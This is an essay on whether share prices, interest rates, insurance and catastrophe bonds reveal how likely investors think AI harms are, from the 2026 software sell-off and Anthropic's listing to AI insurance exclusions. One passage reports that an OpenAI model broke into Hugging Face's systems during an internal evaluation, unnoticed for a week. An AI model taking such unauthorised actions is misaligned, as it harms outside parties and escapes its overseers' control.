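Sixty years later, the investment analyst Peter Berezin of BCA Research made the same argument. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, he estimated a 10% chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year. He still advised clients to hold shares, because what they owned would not matter if that war happened.

Berezin's advice fits the earlier result that fear of extinction is a reason to spend more now rather than swap shares for cash. But few people could or would spend their life savings in the week that a crisis like Cuba's lasts. Share prices in October 1962 could therefore have been much the same whether investors thought the chance of a war that nobody would survive was 1% or 30%.

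Interest rates should be more revealing over a longer period. If all investors had shared Berezin's estimate, the formula from the argument about interest rates implies that the one-year real rate in 2022 would have been more than ten percentage points higher. Rates showed no effect close to that size. Most investors presumably thought the danger was much smaller, but they may also have followed his advice and stopped thinking about it.

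### The peso problem

In a comment published with Ferguson's 2008 paper, Barry Eichengreen lists three reasons why investors may seem calm about a catastrophe. They may correctly judge that it is unlikely. They may have forgotten the danger because the last disaster was long ago. Or they may be worried while something else, such as low interest rates, pushes prices up. Distinguishing between the first two requires knowing how likely the catastrophe really was, and this can seldom be determined from history.

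Economists use the term "peso problem" for the difficulty of judging market prices that reflect a risk that has not yet occurred. From 1954 Mexico held its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar, but in the early 1970s bank deposits in pesos paid more interest than deposits in dollars. Savers in pesos earned more year after year, and the difference looked like a market mistake. In August 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it soon lost more than a third of its value. The extra interest may have been fair payment all along for the risk of a devaluation that had not happened yet.

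The problem remains after the event happens. The next table shows how likely a thirty-year period is to contain no disaster, or exactly one, at different yearly risks of disaster.

| True yearly hazard | No disaster in thirty years | Exactly one disaster in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% |
| 1% | 74% | 22% |
| 3% | 40% | 37% |
| 10% | 4% | 14% |

Suppose that prices imply a yearly hazard of 1%, and critics think it is really 3%. Thirty years without a disaster would support the market's estimate, and exactly one disaster in that time would support the critics', but only weakly, because each outcome is less than twice as likely under one estimate as under the other. One disaster would be strong evidence against an estimate of 0.1%, since it is about thirteen times as likely at 3%. So the war of 1914 is good evidence against investors who had dismissed a great war entirely,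 but weak evidence against those who had thought it unlikely.

Ferguson makes a similar point about the Cold War. It never became a nuclear war, but that doesn't mean the chance was always zero. Nobody would survive extinction to see the last column of the table. However large the risk of extinction is, living investors can only look back on a history without it, so calm investors will seem to have been right.

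For lesser disasters, economists can make much better estimates by pooling data from many countries than by relying on one country's history. Eichengreen cites a study by Robert Barro that counted falls of at least 15% in output per person in 35 countries over the twentieth century and found that they happened in about 1.7% of years. This method works for wars and depressions because many countries have had them, but no country has yet had a catastrophe caused by AI.

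### Which AI harms resemble which cases

Four conditions help explain when investors did well: whether they had seen something similar before, whether they could tell which assets would gain or lose, how soon they would find out if they were right, and whether people who knew the subject were trading.

| Case | Similar past events | Clear winners and losers | Time until the answer | Experts among traders | How prices did |
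|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium, 1953–54 | Few | Yes | Months | Possibly insiders | Rose before the test |
| Challenger, after the explosion | None for the shuttle | Yes | Months | Possibly | Fell most for the right firm within a day |
| Weather futures | Thousands of months | Yes, by contract | Weeks | Yes | Kept up with warming |
| War in 1914 | None for a century | Mostly | Unknown | Bankers | Moved in the last week |
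| War in 1939 | One, within memory | Investors thought so | Years | Bankers | Moved years ahead |
| Senior debt slices before 2007 | None since the 1930s | Yes | Years | Some | Disputed |
| Coronavirus, 2020 | Smaller outbreaks | Mostly | Weeks | Few | Fell a month after the warnings |
| Cuba, 1962 | None | No | Days | Few knew the facts | Hardly moved |

Investors did worst when they had to judge the chance of something that had not begun and that none of them had lived through. Knowing which assets would gain or lose was not enough, since investors in 1914 and early 2020 could have made a fortune and mostly didn't. A short wait before the event was not enough either. Past experience mattered more in the cases of war and weather. Investors did well with hydrogen bombs and shuttle accidents despite having little experience of either, but in those cases they were comparing companies, and the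 event had already happened or was well under way.

Sudden losses at one AI company would most resemble the Challenger case. Investors know how a product failure affects a company's share price, and they could probably tell within hours which company was to blame. Their trading is much less likely to give advance warning, even if engineers inside the company have known of the fault for a year, as they had at Morton Thiokol.

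When AI slowly takes a company's customers, the conditions are more like those for weather futures. New sales figures arrive every quarter, and an investor who misjudges the trend keeps losing money until they change their mind. Share prices should therefore follow such a trend fairly well, at least over the next few quarters.

A share price reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company has to pay for it. The Challenger accident cost Morton Thiokol roughly $200 million, but only $7 million of that went to the families of the astronauts who died. Most of the rest was lost business with NASA. An AI company might avoid that kind of loss if the people it hurt were not its customers.

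An AI disaster that kills many people but leaves markets open has more in common with 1914 and 2020. Most shares would probably fall, so investors who foresaw it could profit, but they have no earlier AI disaster to learn from and no date to prepare for. The people who know most about the danger mostly do research or build AI rather than trade. If investors behaved as they did in 1914 and 2020, prices would begin to move days or perhaps weeks before the worst of the disaster, and calm prices a year earlier would be weak evidence that it wasn't coming. After a first disaster of this kind, investors might watch for the next one years ahead, as they did in the 1930s, and still buy protection against the wrong danger.

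Extinction from AI is most like the nuclear war people feared during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because investors who correctly predict either one earn nothing afterwards. AI is a harder case because the danger may last for decades without ever forcing investors to make up their minds, whereas in 1962 everyone could see that there was a crisis and that it would end soon one way or the other.

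## What share prices show about harms that people survive

Software companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value in early 2026, when investors began to fear that AI would take the companies' customers. Anyone who foresaw the fall could have profited by shorting the shares, and would have survived to use the money. Share prices should therefore reflect this kind of harm if they reflect any harm from AI.

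### The software sell-off

At the end of January, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude agent do legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work. Four days later the S&P index of software and services companies dropped 4%, a loss of more than $285 billion, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, lost nearly 20%, and Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database, lost 16%. The index fell again the next day, its sixth loss in a row. *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* puts the total loss since 28 January at about $830 billion. The losing streak began before the plug-ins came out, so the plug-ins can't explain the whole loss.

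The selling then spread. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors looked for other companies that AI might hurt (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). AppLovin, an advertising software company, lost nearly a fifth of its value.

A plug-in that had been out for four days could hardly have reduced anyone's sales. Investors were lowering their estimates of profits years ahead, which make up most of a share's value. If a company's dividends grow by 4% a year and investors want a return of 9%, only about 21% of the share price comes from the first five years. If investors became sure that AI would have no effect on the company for five years and then destroy it, the shares should fall by 79% at once. A 16% fall, like Thomson Reuters's, would match a rise of about 20 percentage points in the chance of that outcome.

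This counts against the view that investors are too short-sighted to price in any harm from AI. But share prices fell most sharply after Anthropic started selling a product, much as Morton Thiokol's shares fell only after the Challenger exploded.

### An essay about mass unemployment

On Sunday 22 February, the small investment research firm CitriniResearch published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has replaced so many white-collar workers that consumer spending has collapsed. According to Lichtenberg's (2026) summary, the S&P 500 has fallen 38%, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the economy is stuck in a deflationary spiral. CitriniResearch calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" in its preface.

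The S&P 500 fell 1% the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described that week's dip as possibly the first caused in part by a self-published work of fiction. But President Trump had announced on Saturday that he would raise a temporary tariff on imports from 10% to 15%, and *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) put that first among the reasons for the fall.

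Individual shares help to separate the causes. American Express fell 7.2%, which Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) links to the warning of mass unemployment. The link makes sense because the company lends to well-paid office workers. IBM fell 13.1%, its worst day since October 2000, but *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* (Vlastelica, 2026) attributes this to Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Code tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mostly on IBM mainframes. CrowdStrike fell 9.8% after Anthropic released a tool that finds security flaws in software. The essay may have made investors more nervous about all these companies, but it was the most likely main cause only for American Express and similar firms.

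Even if the essay caused the whole 1% fall in the index, few investors can have accepted its forecast. If the market would be 38% lower in the essay's scenario, a 1% fall implies that investors raised their probability of that scenario by only 2.6 percentage points. The ten-year Treasury yield also fell, from 4.08% to 4.03%. Fear of a survivable slump would lower the yield, but so would fear of tariffs or a central banker's remark that day that a March rate cut was a "coin flip".

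The essay described an imagined scenario and contained no secret data. In an efficient market, it should have changed prices only if investors had not already thought the scenario through, or if they expected other people to sell. Either way, the calm market of the previous Friday was poor evidence that investors had considered mass unemployment and dismissed it. Cowen could fairly reply that the episode supports his advice to buy puts, since investors became alarmed long before any disaster and put owners could have sold then.

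The fall in prices doesn't show that the essay's economics were sound. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. The essay's argument is weakest on the money that companies save on wages, which goes to shareholders, to AI companies or to customers through lower prices. If workers lose $100 billion in wages, of which they would have spent $90 billion, and the new recipients spend or invest only $60 billion of it, demand falls by $30 billion. If the recipients put all of it into data centres, demand doesn't fall. A deflationary spiral also requires governments and central banks to fail to make up the shortfall. These conditions could all be met, but a day's trading can't show whether they will be.

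Prices partly recovered. Software shares rebounded slightly after Anthropic announced partnerships, and they rose in July while AI shares fell. The S&P 500 was near a record that month. In *The Chips Are Down*, Krugman warns against reading much into such swings. He lists two other large declines within a year and a half, after the April 2025 tariffs and during the Iran war, that were false alarms about the economy. But a rebound within months is weak evidence against the essay, because the disaster it describes is set in 2028.

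### Accidents and other AI incidents

The best-measured recent loss from faulty software came on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. No AI agent was involved. CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% that day and 13% on the next trading day, cutting the company's value by roughly $19 billion. Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's shareholders lost more than three times that amount in two days, presumably because investors expected customers to leave. Most customers stayed, and by late November the shares had risen above their price before the failure.

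Mark Malek, one of the investors who spoke to Peck, called CrowdStrike "the more realistic template" for how an AI failure would hurt investors. It is a good template for failures that harm a company's own customers. Investors learned within hours which company was at fault, and customers could punish it by switching to a competitor.

Comparable evidence for AI incidents is scarce. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found that shares in five American financial firms lost an average of 21% more than expected shortly after an incident. Other financial firms lost only 0.13% over three days. With five firms, one large loss can dominate the average. If four had lost 5% and the fifth 85%, the average would also be 21%.

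Such studies compare a company's share price after the news with what it would probably have been otherwise, usually estimated from an index of similar companies. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out that the news can move the index too. If an AI company's accident sends its customers to rivals, the rivals' shares rise and the accident looks worse for the company than it was. If investors instead expect regulators to punish the whole industry, all the shares fall and the comparison hides most of the damage. The second error is more serious for anyone worried about a large AI disaster, which would probably hurt all AI companies.

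*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang Renjie, 2026) looks for fear of AI across the whole stock market in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It compares companies by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance problems. Shares in companies with low scores did four percentage points worse than shares in those with high scores, even after adjustment for how much AI might raise each company's productivity. The difference came mostly from scores for data privacy and security, and option prices implied a greater risk of a large fall in the shares of low-scoring companies. This suggests that investors were thinking about misuse of AI very early, but the study covers only two weeks, and companies with low scores may differ in other ways that affected their share prices during that time.

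Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, covered a longer period, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. Shen measured how strongly each share responded to news about four kinds of AI risk, then tested whether investors earned extra returns for holding the more sensitive shares. They reliably earned more only for news about misinformation, where the most sensitive shares returned about half a percentage point more a month than the least sensitive. Coverage peaked when governments passed AI laws or companies made safety commitments, so Shen thinks the shares were responding to clearer policy. Even this result, then, probably has little to do with fear of misinformation. News about failures of AI systems didn't form a usable category, so the study can't show whether investors worry about serious accidents.

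### Companies without a share price

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. It was one of the most alarming AI incidents so far, but OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers were still preparing a listing in September.

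The break-in would be hard to study even if OpenAI had a share price. An event study depends on knowing when investors received the news, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agent was responsible (Stimson, 2026, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). Companies that own part of OpenAI, such as Microsoft, are too large for their share prices to show the effect. If Microsoft is worth $3 trillion and owns a quarter of OpenAI, a $10 billion loss at OpenAI should lower Microsoft's shares by less than a tenth of one percent.

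Other news would hide a change of that size. In July, investors were also reacting to Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that the S&P 500 fell 1.5% around that release and that Zhipu AI, a Chinese competitor, fell 35.1%. It cautions that even these much larger movements are hard to attribute to the release because of company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

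Lawsuits could in principle provide a cleaner test, because they can make a company pay for harm to other people. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following Florida in June, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. In November, California sued over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. If a company is listed, its share price would show within minutes how much investors expected such suits to cost. If it is private, outsiders usually have to wait until it next sells shares to investors, and by then much else has changed.

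More of the leading AI companies now have a share price. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have had one for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised even more in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Investors still bought the shares, which closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, although American indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic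 shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares fell below the offer price a week later.

Investors may not have rejected the warning in Anthropic's prospectus, because it gave them little to react to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Investors also know that a company can get into legal trouble for leaving out a risk but seldom does for including one. Anthropic would probably have printed the warning whether it put the risk at 0.1% or 20%.

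Similarly, companies that warned investors about cyberattacks used to be more likely to suffer one, but the link weakened after American regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) describe this change in *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of what companies tell investors about AI.

### Harm that the company doesn't pay for

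Courts may make a company pay for only a small part of the harm it does to other people, or never establish who was responsible. Contracts can also limit how much a company owes. Delta Air Lines said the CrowdStrike failure cost it $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract with Delta capped CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million.

Even if a court awarded full damages, shareholders could lose only what their shares are worth, because limited liability means they don't owe the company's debts. Suppose an AI company worth $20 billion has a 5% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage to the public. The expected harm is 5% of $1 trillion, or $50 billion. If the accident happens, the company goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose their $20 billion, so their expected loss is 5% of that, or $1 billion. Fully informed investors would therefore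 reduce their valuation of the company by $1 billion, a fiftieth of the expected harm.

| Chance of the accident | Damage to the public | Expected harm to the public | Taken off the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 5% | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| 5% | $10 trillion | $500 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $0.02 billion |

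Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, ten times as much damage has no further effect on the share price. At best, the price can show how likely investors think a ruinous accident is.

The price may even rise as the danger grows. This company might, for example, be able to release a new model that would add $4 billion to its value if nothing goes wrong, but would create the 5% chance of the accident. Shareholders would expect to gain 95% of $4 billion and lose 5% of $20 billion, for a net gain of $2.8 billion, while everyone else would face an expected loss of $50 billion.

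Richer companies can pay for more of the harm they do. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which would cover only about an eighth of $1 trillion in damage. By contrast, a $1 billion fine is 0.03% of the value of a $3 trillion company, far too small to notice among a day's ordinary price changes.

Allmendinger and colleagues provide evidence about which harms companies expect investors to care about. They matched 1,901 AI incidents with the official filings of the companies involved. The filings mentioned the relevant kind of risk, before or soon after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and false output, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Google's owner, Alphabet, had warned investors about the relevant kind of risk before Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. It had given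 no such warning before changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and its next filing didn't mention that kind of risk either.

Companies have become more open about some harms. The share of incidents involving a kind of risk that never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it was still 96% from 2024 onwards. Allmendinger and colleagues can't observe what incidents cost, so some companies may have left out risks that did matter to shareholders. But the pattern fits the idea that harm affects investors when victims can sue or take their business elsewhere. Share prices also can't reflect most of the 9,001 incidents the study collected, because about three quarters involved no company registered with the American securities regulator.

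Legal penalties can change this. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue for banned uses of AI. If investors expect regulators to impose such fines, a share price will reflect more of the harm, and a stable price will be better evidence that the harm is unlikely.

With mass unemployment, the direction of a share price movement can mislead as well as its size. A company that earns $10 million in profit and pays $60 million in wages can triple its profit by replacing half its staff with AI that costs $10 million, so its shares should rise sharply. They would fall only if so many other companies did the same that its customers ran out of money, as the Citrini essay assumed.

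### Buying AI shares out of fear

Some investors may buy AI shares because they fear that AI will make them poorer. In Chen's July 2026 model, an ordinary household lives partly on wages and worries about a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy richer but the household poorer. The household would like to own a stake in whatever replaces its labor, but founders and early investors hold much of that stake, and some of the companies don't exist yet. So it buys the AI shares it can get as partial insurance, which raises their price.

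In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. With risk aversion (γ) of 4, an extra dollar becomes worth $0.75^{-4}$, or about 3.2 times as much to the household. AI companies' dividends also become 3.2 times as large, because their share of the stock market's dividends rises from 15% to 32% while the economy grows by half. Other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs money.

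The table gives some of the prices in the model, as multiples of the yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Raising the yearly chance of a singularity from 0.1% to 1% more than doubles the price of AI shares. The household has become more afraid, though an observer might mistake the higher price for optimism. A greater chance of extinction lowers the price of AI shares and narrows their lead over other shares, because extinction makes the insurance they provide worthless.

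It is hard to tell from share prices alone whether investors fear extinction or a singularity that everyone survives. A 0.8% yearly chance of a singularity in which nobody dies gives almost the same prices as a 1% yearly chance of one with a 20% risk of extinction, even though the second case includes a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction, or about 6% over thirty years.

Chen's human-written preface says that AI agents produced the rest of the paper, and that a result about households blocking AI development is incorrect as written. That result doesn't affect the prices in the table. A bigger weakness is the lack of evidence that real investors think like the household. The paper notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but says that part of the gap comes from higher earnings. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026)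 found that the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive ones around major model releases, which would be expected whether investors hoped for profit or feared displacement.

Anthropic's listing could provide a test of Chen's model, in which AI shares are expensive because households can't buy stakes in private AI companies. If fear explains a large part of the price, other AI companies' shares should become cheaper as companies like Anthropic go public, even if the outlook for those other companies' profits doesn't change.

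### If AI shares are overpriced

AI share prices might also reflect overconfidence. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank also called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others.

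If the Bank is right, the level of AI share prices is poor evidence about harm. For example, if AI shares are properly worth $100 but enthusiasm moves their price between $130 and $170, news of a danger that should take $5 off the price will have no noticeable effect.

A crash would be hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), investors first worried that AI wouldn't work well enough to repay the money spent on it. Early in 2026 they worried that it worked so well it would ruin software companies, and by September they worried about overvaluation. Krugman linked one steep fall in chip shares to new doubts about how much AI helps the businesses that use it, which is nearly the opposite of a worry that AI is dangerously powerful.

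Overpricing distorts comparisons less when they are between companies' share price moves over a day or two. If enthusiasm has inflated two software companies' share prices equally, and one falls further after Anthropic releases a competing product, investors probably still think that company has more to lose. Such a comparison isn't possible for a danger that threatens every AI company at once.

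## Insurance and prediction markets for AI harm

An insurance policy or prediction-market contract pays out on one kind of event, so its price should be a better guide to how likely that event is than a share price, which reflects everything that might happen to a company. For the worst AI harms, though, either nobody sells such a contract or its price has little to do with the probability. Insurers who sell cheap cover against a harm probably think it is unlikely, but insurers who don't sell it at all may think the harm is likely or may have no idea how likely it is.

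### What insurers have excluded

Until recently, most business insurance didn't mention AI. If a company's chatbot gave a customer ruinous advice, the ordinary liability policy might cover the loss simply because nothing in it excluded this. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject.) Most businesses therefore pay no separate premium for AI, and the lack of one is no evidence that AI is safe.

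In late 2025 three large insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG told Illinois regulators that such claims would probably increase. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies that protect directors and professionals, applies even when a client fails to notice that someone else's material came from an AI.

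In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced three optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for the libel-like harms, and CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

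American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers submitted, Trout and colleagues report, but approval only gives an insurer the option to use one. In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). A month earlier, the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, had warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

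Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies. They face the same technology as American insurers, so an exclusion can't simply be a judgment about how dangerous AI is.

The claims that worry insurers are mostly mundane. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, with patents, copyright and privacy among the largest categories. S&P Global gives the example of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had pirated. An insurer could want to avoid paying for such a settlement without having any view on whether AI will kill people.

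### Why an insurer withdraws

Insurance works when many clients face separate risks. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, even a once-in-200-years loss would be only about $19 million.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that a defect hits all of them. Each company's risk is unchanged, and the insurer still pays $10 million on average, but it will pay either nothing or $1 billion. To be sure it can pay, it has to find investors who will keep nearly $1 billion available, and they want a return for taking the risk. The table assumes that they want 8% a year and that the insurer prepares for a one-in-200-year loss, a common regulatory standard.

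| | Separate losses | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| One-in-200-year claims | $19 million | $1,000 million |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.7 million | $79 million |
| Premium per company, before expenses | $10,700 | $89,200 |

Few companies would pay $89,200 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. The insurer can't charge less without shortchanging its investors, so it stops offering the cover, and the price disappears even though the expected loss hasn't changed.

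The shared defect is plausible. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of business deployments. Lyons gives a smaller example, in which a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line could pass thousands of faulty products before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of claims from one mistake.

A lack of past losses has a similar effect. If an insurer can't tell whether the chance of a claim is 0.2% or 1.8%, and thinks the two equally likely, it again expects to pay $10 million, but the true figure is either $2 million or $18 million. Taking on more clients doesn't help, because a wrong estimate is wrong for all of them. For most risks the insurer would start small and learn from its claims. But the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, so last year's claims may be of little use for predicting next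 year's.

Clients may also know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose half of them test their AI carefully and have a 0.2% chance of a $1 million claim, while the careless half have a 1.8% chance. A premium of $10,000 would cover the average loss, but the careful clients don't buy because their expected loss is only $2,000. The insurer is left with clients who cost it $18,000 each and has to raise the premium, which drives away the least careless of those who remain.

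Insurers with good data on a large but predictable loss normally raise their prices, as they do for teenage drivers. Withdrawing coverage is therefore better evidence that losses are uncertain or likely to come all at once than that they are high on average. It is still some evidence of expected losses, since AIG expected more claims and insurers wouldn't bother to exclude a risk that cost nothing. It also shows that people with money at stake take the possibility of large simultaneous losses seriously. But an exclusion is compatible with almost any probability of a catastrophe, so people who fear AI would be wrong to cite it as evidence that insurers have calculated the odds and found them high.

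The history of cyber insurance supports this reading. Lyons recalls that insurers discovered about twenty years ago that they were paying for hacking losses under ordinary policies. They excluded those losses, then sold a great deal of separate coverage for them.

### What cover is on sale

The same may be happening with AI. Specialist insurers sell policies against AI errors, data leaks and copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues. Other insurers add AI to an existing policy, often with a lower limit. S&P Global describes Testudo, a young company that entered the market as larger insurers were retreating. Trout and colleagues call the new products expensive and often narrow. Insurers base each quote on the client's systems and safeguards, so outsiders can't track a market-wide premium as they would a bond yield.

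In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI, and more than two thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. This demand is encouraging for insurers if losses mostly occur independently, but in the example above, the shared defect raised the premium more than eightfold.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for costlier ones, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism and loss of control over AI systems. Nobody can insure against extinction. There is therefore no insurance price for the harms at the centre of the debate about AI risk.

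Cyber insurance does have a price, and it has been low. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. S&P Global reports that this made insurers wary, but quotes a specialist who said the mass claims people feared from AI agents hadn't really appeared yet. In September, Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) still described a "soft market", where insurers could buy protection for themselves cheaply.

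Low cyber insurance prices are evidence against forecasts of huge insured losses from AI-assisted hacking within a year or so, because insurers would have to pay for those losses. They are much weaker evidence about later years. Most policies last only a year, so an insurer that expects large losses in 2029 can charge little now and raise the price later. Cyber policies also commonly exclude or limit losses from war and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the worst things such an attack could cause.

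### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can pass extreme risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put, say, $200 million into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get their money back. The seller of a put option may be bankrupt when the disaster comes, but catastrophe bonds avoid this problem because the money is already in the trust.

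If a bond pays 8 percentage points more than a safe one and investors lose everything in a disaster, they gain on average only if the yearly chance of the disaster is below about 7.5%. Investors normally want to be paid more than their expected loss, so their own estimate is probably well below that. A bond tied to AI disasters would therefore give an upper limit on how likely its buyers thought such a disaster was.

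In September 2026 no such bond seemed close. Brittany Baker of CyberCube, which models cyber risks, told Artemis that AI might lead to new kinds of bond in future. An attack that used AI could trigger existing bonds that cover cyberattacks. In November the insurer Beazley was seeking at least $200 million through its fifth cyber catastrophe bond (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*).

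But these bonds pay only for very large losses. If an insurer has to bear the first $500 million of an event, AI could double its ordinary losses from $100 million to $200 million without costing bondholders anything. The investment firm Man Group made this point about Mythos in July, saying that high thresholds should protect existing bonds from much of the turbulence (Artemis, *Reinsurance linked investment*, 2026). A steady price for a cyber bond is therefore no evidence that AI isn't making hacking worse.

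Investors have also been slow to take on disasters that people cause. The first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States came in 2026, nearly 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Artemis' *AXA XL’s new catastrophe bond* (2026). It raised $67.5 million. Some economists hope that AI bonds would reveal what scattered investors know. Trout and colleagues doubt it, because AI companies know much more than potential buyers do. Someone would first have to measure the risk, which would be expensive, and the price would depend heavily on that person's model.

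### Nuclear power as a precedent

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but nobody knew how often reactors would fail. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover per reactor. This was far more than they offered any other industry, but less than 1% of the possible damage.

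The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 filled part of the gap with a government promise of another $500 million per accident, and it capped total liability at $560 million. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how reluctant private companies were to invest before the act.

Both sides of the nuclear debate used the insurers as evidence. Opponents asked why insurers wouldn't fully cover reactors if the reactors were as safe as the industry claimed, and pointed out that home insurance excluded nuclear accidents. Supporters answered that insurers had no accidents to learn from and couldn't risk all their capital on a single event, however unlikely. They added that the pool's $60 million was a sign of confidence.

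The supporters were right about what the limit meant. If insurers had put the chance of a $7 billion accident at one in 10,000 a year, the expected damage would have been $700,000 a year, which the industry could easily have paid. They would still have refused to cover the whole $7 billion, because one accident could have bankrupted them. The opponents were right that the law left the public exposed. Even an accurate premium for the first $60 million would have been only $6,000 a year, under 1% of the expected damage.

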